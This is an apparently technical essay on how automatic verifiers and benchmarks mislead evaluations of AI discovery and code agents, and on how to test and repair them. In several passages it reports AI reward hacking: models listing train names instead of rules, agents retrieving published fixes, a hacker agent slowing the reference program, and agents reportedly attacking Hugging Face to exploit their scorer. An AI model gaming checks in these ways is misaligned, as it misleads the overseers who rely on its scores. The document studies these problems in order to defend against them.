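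Most of the faults hide progress by making correct code fail. Some tests enforce details that the prompt never mentions, and some prompts contradict the tests. In one task, the prompt's example has one leading space but the test requires two. Other tests check too little, so incomplete code passes. The engineers chose this last fault as the main one in 9.4% of all tasks and the agents in only 4.1%, so the agents seem to have missed many of these cases.

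The pass rate suggests that broken tasks also inflated the score. A model that passes 80.3% of 731 tasks fails about 144. If 249 tasks are broken, the model must have passed at least 105 of them. Weak tests can explain about 69 of these passes. In the other 36 or more, the model passed even though the prompt left out or misstated what the test required. It may have inferred the requirement from nearby code, which is a real skill, or remembered the original change from training. Broken tasks can therefore favour a model that has seen the answer, rather than lowering every model's score by the same amount.

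### The minimum overlap record

The record for Erdős's minimum overlap problem has changed several times in a short period, so a reference score can soon be out of date. The step function h from the earlier example is defined on the interval from 0 to 2 and has an integral of 1. Its score, which should be as low as possible, is the largest overlap between h and a shifted copy of 1 − h. A function that equals one half everywhere scores 0.5.

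| Result | Score | Improvement on the previous result | Improvement on the human record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human record, 2016 | 0.380927 | | |
| AlphaEvolve, 2025 | 0.380924 | 0.000003 | 0.000003 |
| TTT-Discover, 2026 | 0.380876 | 0.000048 | 0.000051 |
| EurekAgent, 2026 | 0.380870 | 0.000006 | 0.000057 |

Xin and colleagues, who built EurekAgent, list both the human record and TTT-Discover's result beside their own. If they had listed only the human record, their improvement would look more than nine times as large. That larger number would also be correct, but it would measure the combined progress of several AI systems since 2016 rather than what EurekAgent added.

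Suppose a new search reaches 0.380900. It beats the human record by 0.000027 and AlphaEvolve's by 0.000024, so the system would report a discovery if it used either as its reference. But it is worse than TTT-Discover's result by 0.000024. The candidate and the scoring program are the same in all three comparisons, so testing the scoring program more thoroughly wouldn't reveal the outdated reference.

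Old values can remain in prompts and code long after a better result appears. *CURIO* (Feng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) adds a curiosity bonus to TTT-Discover's training. Its prompt for the overlap problem still gives 0.38092 as the best published bound, although the paper came out after both TTT-Discover's and EurekAgent's results. Three of the paper's average scores (0.380919, 0.380918 and 0.380880) are below 0.38092, but none is below 0.380876.

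The old value did little harm in this case. The reward is the inverse of the score plus a tiny constant, so it doesn't depend on the stated record. The prompt sets a separate target of 0.38080, which is better than every result in the table. Feng and colleagues mainly compare their method with a version of TTT-Discover that they ran themselves, which doesn't require a record. But if the reward had included a bonus for beating the best published bound, training would have favoured results that were already out of date.

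Rounding causes a smaller error in the opposite direction. Lower scores are better here, and rounding AlphaEvolve's 0.380924 to five decimals gives 0.38092, which is slightly better than the score it reached. A search that found 0.380922 at that time would have set a record but failed to beat the rounded reference. When lower is better, it is safer to round a record up or keep all its digits.

The 0.380880 is an average of three runs, so it doesn't show who holds the record. At least one run must have scored 0.380880 or lower, and that run may or may not have beaten 0.380870. Finding out requires the heights of the best function, which are easy to check. Each height must lie between 0 and 1, the n heights must add up to n/2, and, as with AlphaEvolve's step functions, the program only needs to compute the overlap at shifts by whole steps. Anyone can check EurekAgent's published function the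 same way and compare the two scores under one rule.

### Choosing a weaker rival

A comparison can exaggerate progress even when all its numbers are up to date. Xin and colleagues also tried the GPU competition that TTT-Discover had entered, using an Nvidia A100. Their best program took 2,005 microseconds, 10.8% faster than TTT-Discover's program, which was the best earlier AI result. But it was only 4.3% faster than the best human entry, which had by then overtaken TTT-Discover's program. It was 12.8% faster than the second-best human entry, which took 2,300 microseconds.

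The competition had closed, so they could not get an official time. They downloaded the leading programs and ran them all on the same GPU, in random order, with the original tests. The reference is therefore current and measured under the same conditions as the new program. Rerunning the programs takes more work than copying times from the leaderboard, and it is only possible if earlier competitors have published their programs.

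For the packing of 26 circles, the same paper gives about 2.634 as the best human result. EurekAgent's score is 0.002 higher. Its lead over the best strictly valid packing is less than a hundredth of that, and the verifier's tolerance can explain this smaller lead. A reader who looked only at the human column would think the system had found a far better packing than people had.

### Problems that were not open

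Many open problems have no reference answer, only the label "open". In principle, the label means that no solution exists yet, so the first valid proof must be a discovery. *Formal Conjectures* makes this argument for its collection of Lean statements, and adds that a model's training data can't contain a solution to a problem nobody has solved.

The argument holds only if the label is right. The project froze a set of 100 open statements so researchers could compare systems on the same problems. It has since reclassified 17 of them as solved. Formal proofs appeared for 13, one followed from a newly settled conjecture, and three turned out to have already been settled in the literature.

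These 17 cases include two of the faults. The labels of 14 were presumably right at first and then went out of date. The other three were wrong from the start, so a system that proved one on the first day would have received credit for someone else's discovery. A Lean proof would still have been useful as formal confirmation, but it would not have been new mathematics. Three in 100 is a minimum for labels that were wrong from the start, because the project can only count the old solutions that someone has noticed.

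The frozen set keeps all 100 statements so that systems can be compared over several years, but the meaning of the scores changes over time. In the first tests, with modest budgets, three systems solved none of the 100. A later model trained on the 13 formal proofs could score 13% without discovering anything. To address this, *Formal Conjectures* updates the labels in the main collection and releases a second frozen set of 100, for which the count starts again at zero.

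GPT-5 found published papers that solved ten Erdős problems listed as open on the Erdős Problems website. The wrong label led Kevin Weil, then a vice president at OpenAI, to post in October 2025 that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten problems that nobody had solved before. Thomas Bloom, the mathematician who runs the website, objected that the post misrepresented what had happened. On his site, "open" meant only that he didn't know of a paper that solved the problem. Weil deleted the post.

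Finding a forgotten solution is valuable and could easily take a mathematician days. The mistake was to treat a literature search as a proof. Checking the mathematics could not have caught this mistake, because the solutions were correct.

Yao and colleagues, whose OpenFrontiers collection appeared in the previous section, measured how easily agents can do the same thing. They gave seven models 40 problems that had been solved in 2026, with a three-hour limit on each. The models each solved between zero and seven problems without web access, and up to 27 with live access. In 167 of the 181 live-access attempts that produced accepted solutions, the agent had opened a page with a known solution.

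A Google DeepMind system had solved one of the problems, number 152 on Bloom's list, and the Lean proof had been public since April 2026. None of the 28 attempts without that information succeeded, but 11 of the 14 with live access did, each after the agent had opened the problem's page or its discussion thread, which links to the proof. If the problem had still been labelled "open", a verifier would have recorded all 11 as solutions to an open Erdős problem.

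### Keeping the reference up to date

To deal with records that change, benchmark designers have tried leaving the record fixed, replacing it after every success, measuring how far a result goes beyond it, and noting when each problem was open. Each choice makes some comparisons between systems harder.

*Measuring AI Progress Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (Wang, Motwani and colleagues, 2026) introduces HorizonMath, a set of 113 problems, most of them unsolved. For problems that ask for a better bound, a candidate passes if it strictly beats a published baseline, which stays fixed. The paper reports six new results, three from GPT-5.4 Pro and three from GPT-5.6 Sol, that answer an open question or improve on the best published value.

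A fixed baseline makes it easy to compare a model from 2026 with one from 2028. But as Manrique and colleagues point out, the baseline stays the same even after a model beats it. Once one of the six results is public, a later model can pass by copying it. The pass rate then measures a mixture of discovery and memory, and the share of memory grows each year.

SqueezeBench replaces the record after every success. Each of its ten problems is to find a function f(n) whose values mathematicians know only for small n, and the benchmark stores a lower and an upper bound on f(n) as the current records. To replace a record, a system must submit a new function and prove in Lean that it is a valid bound, that it is at least as good as the record for every n, and that it is strictly better for at least one n. The last condition stops a system from getting credit twice for the same bound.

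The starting records were deliberately much weaker than the published ones, so early improvements are little evidence of new mathematics. Agents based on Claude Opus 5 had 82 submissions accepted and improved all 20 records, but did not go beyond the literature. Starting from those records, agents based on newer models had 60 more submissions accepted and improved 19 of the 20 again. At the end, eight of the ten problems still had at least one record behind the literature in long-run growth.

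One SqueezeBench problem concerns the Ramsey number R(5,5), the smallest number of people among whom there must be five who all know one another or five who are all strangers. The benchmark's record is an upper bound of 58, but the published bound is 46. A system that proved a bound of 57 could therefore set a new SqueezeBench record with a result 11 above the published bound.

The benchmark's strictness partly explains the gap. SqueezeBench limits how much computing a proof may use, and some published bounds come from long computer searches that have no short proof, so the benchmark's records may be weaker than the ones experts accept. For example, an exhaustive search has shown that the shortest ruler with 28 marks and no repeated distance has length 585. The benchmark has a ruler of that length, but its lower bound is only 536, so proving a bound of 537 would count as an improvement.

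Manrique and colleagues compared the records with the literature separately and call this early period a catch-up phase. They found one possible exception, an upper bound for a problem about triangles in graphs. For 100 vertices, the new bound is 529, and the best they could derive from published work is 566. They claim only that they found no published bound as good, and a literature search can't prove that none exists.

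A changing record also makes the number of successes a poor way to compare systems. The 60 later submissions had to beat stronger records than the 82 earlier ones, and the later agents had more time. The designers therefore recommend starting each system from the same stored set of records, with the same budget, and comparing the bounds the systems reach.

The Endless Exam scores a valid construction by dividing its size by the size of the reference, or the reverse if smaller is better, with no upper limit. A score of 1 matches the reference. In the Schur example, 5,286 scores 1.049 against the old reference of 5,041, and 5,362 scores 1.064, so the score distinguishes two improvements that a simple threshold would treat alike.

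Its 69 problems also show what a weak baseline can do to an average. For 30 of them, the reference is the best published construction that the designers adopted. For the other 39, it is the output of a standard algorithm, which may be worse than published work. The table gives the average scores of three models with access to code and the web:

| Model | 30 published records | 39 algorithmic baselines | Overall score (100 matches the references) |
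|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.961 | 1.37 | 119 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.998 | 1.76 | 143 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.985 | 2.43 | 180 |

No model beat any of the 30 published records, yet all three have overall scores well above 100. Opus 5.5 leads overall because of the problems that have weaker references, where a few large ratios can strongly affect the score. On one such problem, about codes of length 64, GPT-6 Astra's construction was nine times as large as the baseline, which alone adds 13 points to Astra's overall score. On the published records, Astra is slightly ahead of Opus. Zhang reports the two groups separately, and the results on published records are the relevant ones for readers interested in discoveries.

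The references stay fixed within each version of the exam, so scores within a version are comparable, but a new version changes the scale. The same Schur partition of 5,362 scores 1.064 against the reference from 2000 and exactly 1 against the current one.

Each record in OpenFrontiers stores a problem's status as given in the source, along with the date of that report. The label "open" means that the source listed the problem as open on that date, and Yao and colleagues don't claim to have verified it. They label 46% of the records "unassessed", mainly because old workshop lists don't show whether anyone has solved the problems since.

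For the smaller set of 200 problems used to test models, they did search for earlier solutions. When they reviewed an earlier version of 90 problems, they moved four from open to solved and removed two listed as solved. One of the two had an answer in the older literature, so it had never been a new result of 2026. The other's claimed solution was wrong. If that problem had stayed listed as solved, a system that actually solved it would have been credited only with a rediscovery.

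Dates also determine which problems are a fair test for a given model. Yao and colleagues exclude a problem if its solution appeared before the model's training data ended, or if a model from the same developer produced the key idea. This is a sensible way to prevent models from relying on memorized solutions, but it soon leaves few problems to test. Of the 40 solved problems, 33 were eligible for Kimi-K3, whose cutoff is June 2026, but only five were eligible for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, whose cutoff is in September. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's score of one out of five can't usefully be compared with Kimi-K3's three out of 33, and the next model may have no eligible problems unless somebody adds new ones.

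To see how the four designs differ, suppose the best published value for some problem is 100 in 2026. Someone publishes 110 in 2027, which settles the problem, and a system finds 110 again in 2028.

| Design | Verdict in 2028 | Difficulty in comparing systems over time |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed baseline (HorizonMath) | Pass | The test stays the same, but a pass no longer implies a discovery |
| Updated record (SqueezeBench) | No credit, if someone has submitted the 110 | Later systems face stronger records |
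| Uncapped score (The Endless Exam) | 1.10, or 1.00 if a new version has adopted the 110 | Each version has its own scale |
| Dated checks (OpenFrontiers) | A rediscovery at most, and only if the model's training data ended before the solution appeared | Each model has its own set of eligible problems |

A benchmark can avoid much of this loss by storing the constructions along with their dates. A ratio of 1.064 means little once the reference has changed, but anyone can divide 5,362 by a new reference, or check whether 5,362 was a record on the day a system found it. Correcting an answer key is just as simple if the systems' original answers are available, because a program can grade them again. But for problems that are merely labelled open, someone has to search the literature again each time a system claims a solution.

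## Testing and repairing a verifier before the search

Researchers usually discover a verifier's faults after a search or training run has exploited them, although a short test beforehand would have revealed many. An evaluator can test the verifier on candidates whose correct scores are known. Good solutions should come first, because a verifier that rejects everything would pass a test made up only of bad ones.

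### Known good and known bad candidates

*The Verification Horizon* (2026), a paper by the team that develops the Qwen models, uses a minimal version of this test for coding tasks. Each task comes from a real software repair, and a test script can serve as the verifier only if it fails the unrepaired software and passes the repaired version. An AI agent rewrites any script that doesn't meet both conditions. The paper acknowledges that this doesn't guarantee that the tests match the task description. One good and one bad program are also a very small sample, so an evaluator should add good solutions that work in different ways.

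The first bad candidates to try are trivial ones, such as an empty answer, a function that is zero everywhere or a program that returns its input unchanged. It also helps to include cases in which a correct program has to stop with an error. *Multi-step SWE* (2026), a benchmark of long coding projects, tests interpreters for the programming language Lua partly on programs that must end in an error, so an interpreter that ignores errors and runs every program to the end can't pass.

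An evaluator can also generate bad candidates automatically, a method called fuzzing. Ray (2026), in *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, wrote deliberately faulty verifiers and a strict counterpart for each, then ran both on the same candidates. Any candidate that only the faulty verifier accepts points to something that needs repair. For arithmetic answers, Ray added the missing checks one at a time:

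| Check added | Wrong answers accepted (of 120) |
|---|---|
| None (the verifier takes the first number in the response) | 100 |
| The response must mark its final answer | 28 |
| The response must not contradict itself | 28 |
| The number must match within a tight tolerance | 0 |

These rates describe faults that Ray planted, so they don't show how common such faults are in practice. Ray also ran existing software on 100 arithmetic responses, 60 of them wrong. The library math-verify accepted 10 of the wrong ones, which mentioned the right number without giving it as a final answer. A stricter verifier based on SymPy, a program for symbolic mathematics, accepted none of them. Both accepted all 40 correct responses, but the stricter one could not parse 24 of the 100, compared with 10 for math-verify. All 24 happened to be wrong, but a correct answer in one of those formats would also have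 failed.

A third program, which checks the structure of data, rejected all 80 faulty examples it received, but only because it could not read any of them. The set contained no correct examples, so the false positive rate would not have revealed the problem. Ray therefore recommends reporting how many candidates a verifier could read as well as how many it accepted.

### Equivalent answers should get the same score

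A correct answer stays correct when its wording or format changes but its meaning doesn't, for instance when a full stop is added or a fraction is written in another form. If a verifier accepts the original but rejects the rewrite, the rejection is a false negative, and confirming this doesn't require an expert. Esther Xin (2026) used this method in *Where the Verifier Fails* to test four configurations of common mathematics verifiers, with 4,990 reference answers and 43 kinds of rewriting. Some of the rewrites changed the answer's meaning, to test for false positives.

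The acceptance range of 53.8% to 95.2% that Gupta and Joshi cite comes from this audit. Xin scored each configuration only on the forms it is meant to handle, so the sets of answers differed slightly. But two of the four configurations were settings of the same library, math-verify, and they gave different verdicts on half of the pairs. A model's benchmark score can therefore depend on a setting that papers rarely report.

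With math-verify's default setting, spaces and punctuation caused 93% of the wrong rejections, and such faults are easy to repair. However, half of the test cases for this setting involved spaces or punctuation, so the 93% partly reflects the choice of tests. Rewritten sets failed about as often (37.5%, compared with 37.2% for spaces and punctuation) but made up far fewer of the test cases. Anyone whose problem has sets as answers should test those separately.

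One of the other verifiers accepted only 87.3% of equivalent answers, but it rejected none and failed to return a verdict on the rest. A search would probably give zero reward for either a crash or a wrong rejection, but a crash calls for a better parser, while a wrong rejection calls for a better comparison.

In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) measured how often a verifier rejects correct answers that models write themselves, which Xin's rewrites don't show. They used more than 250,000 mathematics problems. A 7-billion-parameter model answered each problem four times, and a widely used rule-based verifier marked about 226,000 of the answers wrong. Two language models then rechecked these answers, and both judged about 87,000 (38.5%) correct. The researchers read 200 of the 87,000 and disagreed with the models on only one.

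The 38% is a share of the responses marked wrong, not of all the model's responses, as the paper's abstract describes it. False negatives made up about 9% of all responses, which numbered roughly a million. Most of them arose because the answer or the key contained ordinary words. Differences in formatting and notation, such as an interval written as an inequality, were the next most common cause.

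These errors can remove whole questions from training, because GRPO learns nothing when every attempt at a question gets the same score. Early in training, with eight attempts per question, the rule-based verifier found no correct attempt on 50% of the questions. According to the language models, only 35% had no correct attempt, so the policy got no credit on 15% of the questions even though it had solved each of them at least once.

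Xu and colleagues' remedy is TinyV, a small language model that rechecks the answers the rules reject. It improved results by up to 10% on a set of problems chosen because their answers are hard to verify. Because TinyV checks only rejected answers, it can't remove false positives, and it may add new ones. It needs its own test with empty answers and generic openings, which other language-model judges have wrongly accepted.

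### Renaming the objects in a task

An evaluator can also rewrite the task and check whether a solution still works. Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) did this with train puzzles in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*. Each puzzle describes several trains and their cars, and gives each train's direction, east or west. The model must find a logical rule that explains the directions, such as "a train goes east if it has a red car".

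Many differently worded rules can be correct, so comparing a model's rule with an answer key would reject some correct rules. The usual verifier instead applies the rule to the trains and checks whether every label is right. Because it checks only the labels, a model can pass by listing the eastbound trains by name, without explaining why they go east.

Helff and colleagues' test renames every train and car but keeps their colours and other properties, so a rule about red cars still gives the right labels while a list of the old names does not. An answer that passes the original check but fails the renamed one counts as a shortcut. The test needs only the model's final answer, so outsiders can also use it on commercial models.

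On 1,000 puzzles, GPT-5 took the shortcut 4 times, GPT-5 mini at its highest reasoning effort 83 times, and GPT-5 nano 368 times. More than 90% of the shortcuts came from the harder half of the puzzles. GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and other models without this kind of reinforcement learning never took the shortcut. Some shortcuts were disguised as rules, with a condition that just listed individual cars.

Helff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning with automatic verifiers causes the behaviour. The comparison between models is only moderate evidence for this, because OpenAI does not publish how it trained its models, and two of the three open OLMo models with such training took no shortcuts. The researchers got better evidence by training two copies of a 7-billion-parameter model identically except for the verifier. With the label-only check, the scores on the original and renamed puzzles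 rose together until about step 250. The original score then kept rising while the renamed one stalled, and after 500 steps they were about 3.5 points apart on a scale of 10. With the renamed check as the reward, the gap stayed close to zero.

This result comes from a single pair of runs on one type of puzzle, but it is what one would expect, since the renamed check gives no reward for a list of names. Renaming doesn't catch every empty answer. A rule that described each eastbound train by its exact combination of cars would pass the renamed check without capturing the pattern. Testing the rule on new trains would reveal the problem.

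### Slightly damaged solutions

Very bad candidates show whether a verifier works at all. To find out how small an error it can detect, an evaluator can add a small error to a correct solution. Xin changed whole-number answers by one. Three of the four verifiers rejected every changed answer. The fourth allowed a relative error of one in 10,000, so it rejected every changed answer when the correct answer was below 10,000 and accepted every one when it was 10,000 or more.

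Its overall false positive rate on this test was 16%, which does not reflect the rate in either group. Such a verifier would be useless above the threshold in a search for larger constructions. For example, it would treat a new construction of size 10,001 as equal to a record of 10,000.

Damaging a valid solution by increasing amounts also shows the verifier's true tolerance. Suppose the stated tolerance for the 26 circles is one millionth. The evaluator can take a circle that touches another and increase its radius by half a millionth, which should pass, and then by two millionths, which should fail. If the second packing also passes, the code is looser than its description. To damage a proof, the evaluator could reverse an inequality or delete a necessary step.

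A damaged solution need not score zero. *Evaluator implementation patterns*, part of Google Cloud's guidance for AlphaEvolve users, recommends a score of 0.8 for a program that passes four of five tests, because partial credit indicates that the program is nearly right. This works as long as the program can't make up the missing 0.2 in another way. If the score also rewards speed, a fast program that fails a test could outrank every correct one.

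### Penalties, seeds and separation

Many verifiers penalize a candidate that violates a constraint by subtracting w times the violation from its score. If w is too small, the candidate can gain more score by breaking the constraint than it loses to the penalty. Google Cloud's *Reward hacking prevention* advises users to increase w substantially when this happens, and to state in the problem description that such solutions are invalid regardless of score.

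For the circle packings, allowing every overlap and protrusion to reach t raises the best possible sum of radii by about 15.6t. If the penalty is w times the largest violation, w must therefore exceed about 15.6. With w = 10, a violation of t raises the total score by about 5.6t, so the search will make the circles overlap. With w = 20, the same violation lowers the total by about 4.4t, and the best packing is a valid one. Few problems allow such a calculation, but an evaluator can always score a good solution and several damaged versions to check that the damage lowers the total.

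Google Cloud recommends very large penalties, such as −10,000, mainly for programs that fail basic checks or exploit the verifier. For near misses, it recommends a penalty that shrinks as the candidate approaches a valid solution. It also warns that when an objective adds up several scores, AlphaEvolve may optimize the easiest one and neglect the others. The remedy is to lower that score's weight, which may take two or three trial runs.

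If a verifier tests each candidate on different random inputs, a mediocre candidate can win because its inputs were easy. Google Cloud therefore recommends fixed random seeds, which give all candidates the same inputs. Over thousands of attempts, however, a search can adapt to those particular inputs, so the guidance also recommends testing the winners on data that the search has not used.

Some of Google Cloud's other suggested checks are useful for flagging suspicious programs but should not reject them automatically. One is to run a program twice on the same input and require identical output. This exposes programs that depend on luck, but it would also reject a legitimate randomised algorithm that does not fix its own seed. Another is to flag any program that finishes within microseconds, since it may contain a stored answer. Some good programs are that fast, so a person should read the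 code before rejecting the program.

The verifier should also be out of the candidate's reach. Google Cloud recommends keeping the scoring code in a separate file that the language model can't see, and confirming that a candidate has changed only the part of the program it was supposed to. The verifier in *Multi-step SWE* rebuilds each program from source and runs it under a restricted account that can neither write the reward nor read the expected outputs. It also stops all the agent's processes before computing the reward. Because some of the benchmark's tests are public, the verifier adds versions of them with altered values, whose correct outputs the agent has never seen.

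Agents may attack outside systems to learn about a hidden verifier. *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (Mother Jones, 2026) reports that METR found OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 to help them work out how to exploit the automated system that scored them.

### Repair by hackers and fixers

Language models can search for a verifier's faults on behalf of its designers. In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, researchers first asked three frontier models to pass tasks from five benchmarks without solving them. The models could not see the verifiers, yet they succeeded on 323 of 1,968 tasks (16%). Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) then built a repair loop with three agents:

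1. A hacker tries to pass the verifier without doing the task. It gets up to three attempts per round.
2. A fixer changes the verifier so that it rejects the successful attempt.
3. A solver attempts the task honestly. If it fails, the loop discards the change and sends the failure to the fixer for the next round.

The loop ends when the hacker finds nothing more or the budget runs out. It works better when the hacker can read the verifier's code, which an agent normally couldn't do, and when fixers share their repairs across tasks that use the same software. In one case, a hacker found that it could raise a program's speedup by slowing down the reference program. A stronger model without access to the code missed this fault in all 49 attempts.

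Zhong and colleagues ran the loop on KernelBench with a fairly weak model, Gemini 3 Flash, and tested the resulting verifier against a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. To save time, they used the benchmark's reference solution as the solver. The table shows how often the stronger model got past the verifier, with and without hints from published exploits, and how often the verifier accepted that model's honest programs.

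| KernelBench verifier | Attacks with hints that succeeded | Attacks without hints that succeeded | Honest programs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 62% | 76% | 98% |
| After the loop | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| After the loop and a further correction | 0% | 0% | 98% |

The loop had built a verifier that blocked every attack but also rejected every honest program. One of its repairs disabled the standard PyTorch function for loading custom GPU code, which the task instructions use. The reference solution never calls that function, so it kept passing and the loop did not detect the problem. The researchers then showed the fixer some honest programs that had failed. It relaxed two of its repairs, and the verifier still blocked every attack.

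The 0% for attacks is also incomplete, because an attack counted as successful only if the reported speedup was at least 12. A trick that made a program look twice as fast would have counted as blocked. The threshold excludes a few programs whose reduced precision is arguably legitimate, but it also misses modest false speedups, which a hardware limit can't catch either.

On Terminal Bench, a set of varied command-line tasks, the solver was a language model. Across 77 tasks, the success rate of attacks fell from 39% to 17% without hints and from 50% to 39% with hints. The share of honest attempts that were accepted also fell, from 76.1% to 65.2%. In one task, the agent had to debug a statistical model, and the fixer added a test that compared the model's calculations with those of the reference solution. The test stopped a hack, but it also rejected attempts that changed the model's objective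 in a reasonable way.

Some of the newly rejected attempts may have been honest but wrong, in which case the stricter verifier was right to reject them. The solver's agreement is still weak protection, because it only shows that the verifier accepts one solution. A better safeguard would be a varied set of correct solutions that the verifier must still accept after every repair.

Some faults can't be repaired in the verifier. One Terminal Bench task requires the agent to overwrite a file several times before deleting it, so that nobody can recover the contents. Inside the test environment, the result looks the same as an ordinary deletion. A fair test would need access to the underlying disk.

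### Running each new test on the reference solution

A repair often adds a new test, which can itself be wrong. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) examined 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and found 14 whose tests accepted a deliberately incorrect program. A language model then wrote additional tests for 11 tasks that needed repair. In the first version of the procedure, another language model read each new test and judged whether it would block the incorrect program. By that model's judgment, the procedure repaired 10 of the 11 tasks.

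Rajan ran eight of the approved tests, and only one worked as intended. Six failed on the reference solution, so they would have rejected correct code. One of the six required a function to decode text that it is supposed to encode. The judge had reasoned about what the tests were meant to check and missed that most of them didn't check it.

The revised procedure therefore runs every new test on the reference solution before the judge sees it. Of the 105 tests that gave a clear result, 65 (61.9%) failed and were useless. Rajan estimates that only 3 of the 11 tasks would have been repaired with this check but no second attempts. When the model could replace the failed tests, 9 tasks were repaired. A plain request for more tests also led to 9 repairs, so telling the model to try something different made no difference. Using one vote from the judge instead of three reduced the number to 8.

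With only 11 tasks, differences of one or two mean little, but the failure rate of 61.9% is far too high to be due to chance. The gate tries a test on only one correct solution, so it accepts a test that requires some arbitrary detail of that solution. It also still relies on the judge to decide whether the test blocks the incorrect program. Running the test on that program would show whether it does, and would take little extra compute.

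Weak tests seem to affect published scores too. Across 134 submissions to SWE-bench Verified, models passed the 14 weak tasks about 14 percentage points more often than the others, after an adjustment for difficulty. Rajan's 95% confidence interval runs from 11.8 to 16.5 points, but its width mainly reflects the number of models. All of them faced the same 14 weak tasks, which come from only two software projects, so those tasks may have been easier for some other reason. The study also doesn't test whether models trained on the repaired tasks become better programmers. Zhang's experiment with leaky programming tests found little difference in a similar comparison.

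### Whether a fixed verifier can last

*The Verification Horizon*, a paper from the Qwen team, argues that no fixed reward function can remain effective as policies become more capable. Every verifier only approximates what people want, and a stronger policy will eventually exploit the difference. If it doesn't, it will reach the maximum score and stop learning from the reward. The paper concludes that developers must keep improving the verifier along with the policy.

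Its best evidence comes from training a model to fix software. The tests checked only the final code, so the model could earn a reward by looking up the published solution. Attempts that retrieved such material passed 72.3% of the time, compared with 60.0% for all attempts. The researchers therefore added a monitor that reads every command and penalises suspicious behaviour. After each stretch of training, an AI reviewer examined new attempts and added any new tricks to the monitor's list.

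Without the monitor, the pass rate stayed high while the share of passes without suspicious behaviour fell sharply late in training. With it, suspicious passes dropped from 28.6% to 0.6% on average across three benchmarks, and clean passes rose from 40.2% to 60.5%. However, the same monitor classified passes as clean, so any trick it missed would have gone unpenalised and counted as a clean pass. The true improvement could therefore be smaller.

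The claim fits software repair well, because a request to fix software leaves many requirements unstated and an agent can reach a passing result in many unintended ways. It is too strong for problems with an exact check. For a packing of 26 circles, 429 exact comparisons correctly determine whether the packing is valid, however capable the search becomes. Saturation isn't a problem here either, because the score stops rising only when the search has found the best possible packing.

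*Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) trained a policy to find counterexamples to false mathematical statements. Each statement had its own program that checked the proposed counterexamples symbolically. A language model wrote these programs, so they could easily have contained mistakes. One of the researchers, who had graduate training in the subject, independently judged 177 of the policy's answers, including 101 that the programs had accepted. The audit found no errors caused by the programs and no sign of reward hacking. A sample of this size could miss an error that affects up to about 3% of accepted answers, and a stronger policy might find faults that this one didn't.

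*The Verification Horizon* also appeals to Rice's theorem, which implies that no program can decide for every possible program whether it behaves correctly. But a verifier doesn't have to decide every case if it requires a proof with each program and rejects any program without one. This produces false negatives when correct programs lack proofs, but the policy can learn to supply them. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) trained a model this way and raised its success rate on DafnyBench, a set of programs with formal proofs, from 66.1% to 93.5%. Even so, the reward included a separate integrity audit that could override the proof checker.

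## Checking a claimed improvement after the search

A verifier that passed every test before the search may still have a fault that only the search exposes, so a claimed record needs another check at the end. By then there is one candidate to examine instead of thousands, which makes it practical to run checks that were too slow or took too much compute during the search.

### Splitting a reported gain

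A reported gain can combine a real improvement with verifier error, reference error and selection noise, which arises because the candidate that measures best may have done so partly by luck. Suppose a search for a faster version of a program finds one that measures 900 microseconds against a record of 1,000, a gain of 10%. The table shows how much of that gain might remain after three checks.

| Check | Winning program (µs) | Reference (µs) | Remaining gain | Part removed |
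|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 900 | 1,000 | 10% | |
| Fresh timings of the winner | 920 | 1,000 | 8% | Selection noise |
| Independent verifier | 945 | 1,000 | 5.5% | Verifier error |
| Current reference | 945 | 970 | 2.6% | Reference error |

In symbols, let m be the time the search reported, m̄ the average of fresh timings, t the time under a correct verifier, r the reference the search used and r* the correct, current one. Then

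r − m = (r* − t) + (m̄ − m) + (t − m̄) + (r − r*).

The terms on the right are the real improvement (25 microseconds), selection noise (20), verifier error (25) and reference error (30). They add up to the reported 100 microseconds.

The average of the new timings must exclude the timing that won the search, because the search picked the program partly because that timing happened to be fast. If a single timing has a standard deviation of 10 microseconds, the average of 20 new ones has a standard error of about 2 microseconds, which is small enough to distinguish 945 from 970 microseconds. A score without randomness, such as the sum of a packing's radii, has no selection noise to remove.

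Repeating the measurement doesn't remove verifier error, such as a timer that ignores work on a stream. Finding this kind of error requires a second verifier, written from the problem statement without copying the first one's code and run on the released certificate. For a program, the certificate is the complete source code. If the two verifiers disagree, the new one may be at fault, so a person should look at the exact condition on which they differ. If the candidate is invalid, as when a program gives wrong output, there is no improvement to break down and no reason to compare running times.

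For the last check, the evaluator searches for newer results and runs the best existing program with the same verifier on the same machine. This can also increase the measured gain, which an evaluator who only looks for inflated claims could miss. Suppose the old record of 1,000 microseconds came from a faster machine, and the same program takes 1,030 on the current one. If the new program takes 945, the real improvement is 85 microseconds, or 8.3%.

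### Proxy and held-out scores over a run

Scores recorded during the run can show when an error began to affect the search. The best proxy score so far can never fall, so its rise is weak evidence of progress. Plotting the held-out score of the leading candidate at each point in the run is more useful.

If the two scores separate midway, it is worth inspecting the candidates from around that point. Gupta and Joshi call the separation a plateau when the true reward stalls while the proxy rises, and a divergence when the true reward falls. In one experiment they cite, a policy trained against a language-model judge began to diverge near step 450. In another, the reward came from a model that scores individual reasoning steps, and accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems fell from 71% to 31%.

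A gap between visible and held-out scores can also have innocent causes. The held-out problems may be harder, the held-out tests may wrongly reject good answers, the winner may have had lucky measurements, or the program may fit the visible cases too closely without cheating. In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) used the private tests from AtCoder optimisation contests to rescore programs written by four search systems. Two systems overfitted on at least 30% of their problems. On one problem, OpenEvolve's program gained 1,606 rating points on the private tests, while ShinkaEvolve's lost 1,610 even though its public score had improved. The comparison had only 30 pairs of runs and problems, or seven to eight per system on average, so 30% may mean two or three problems.

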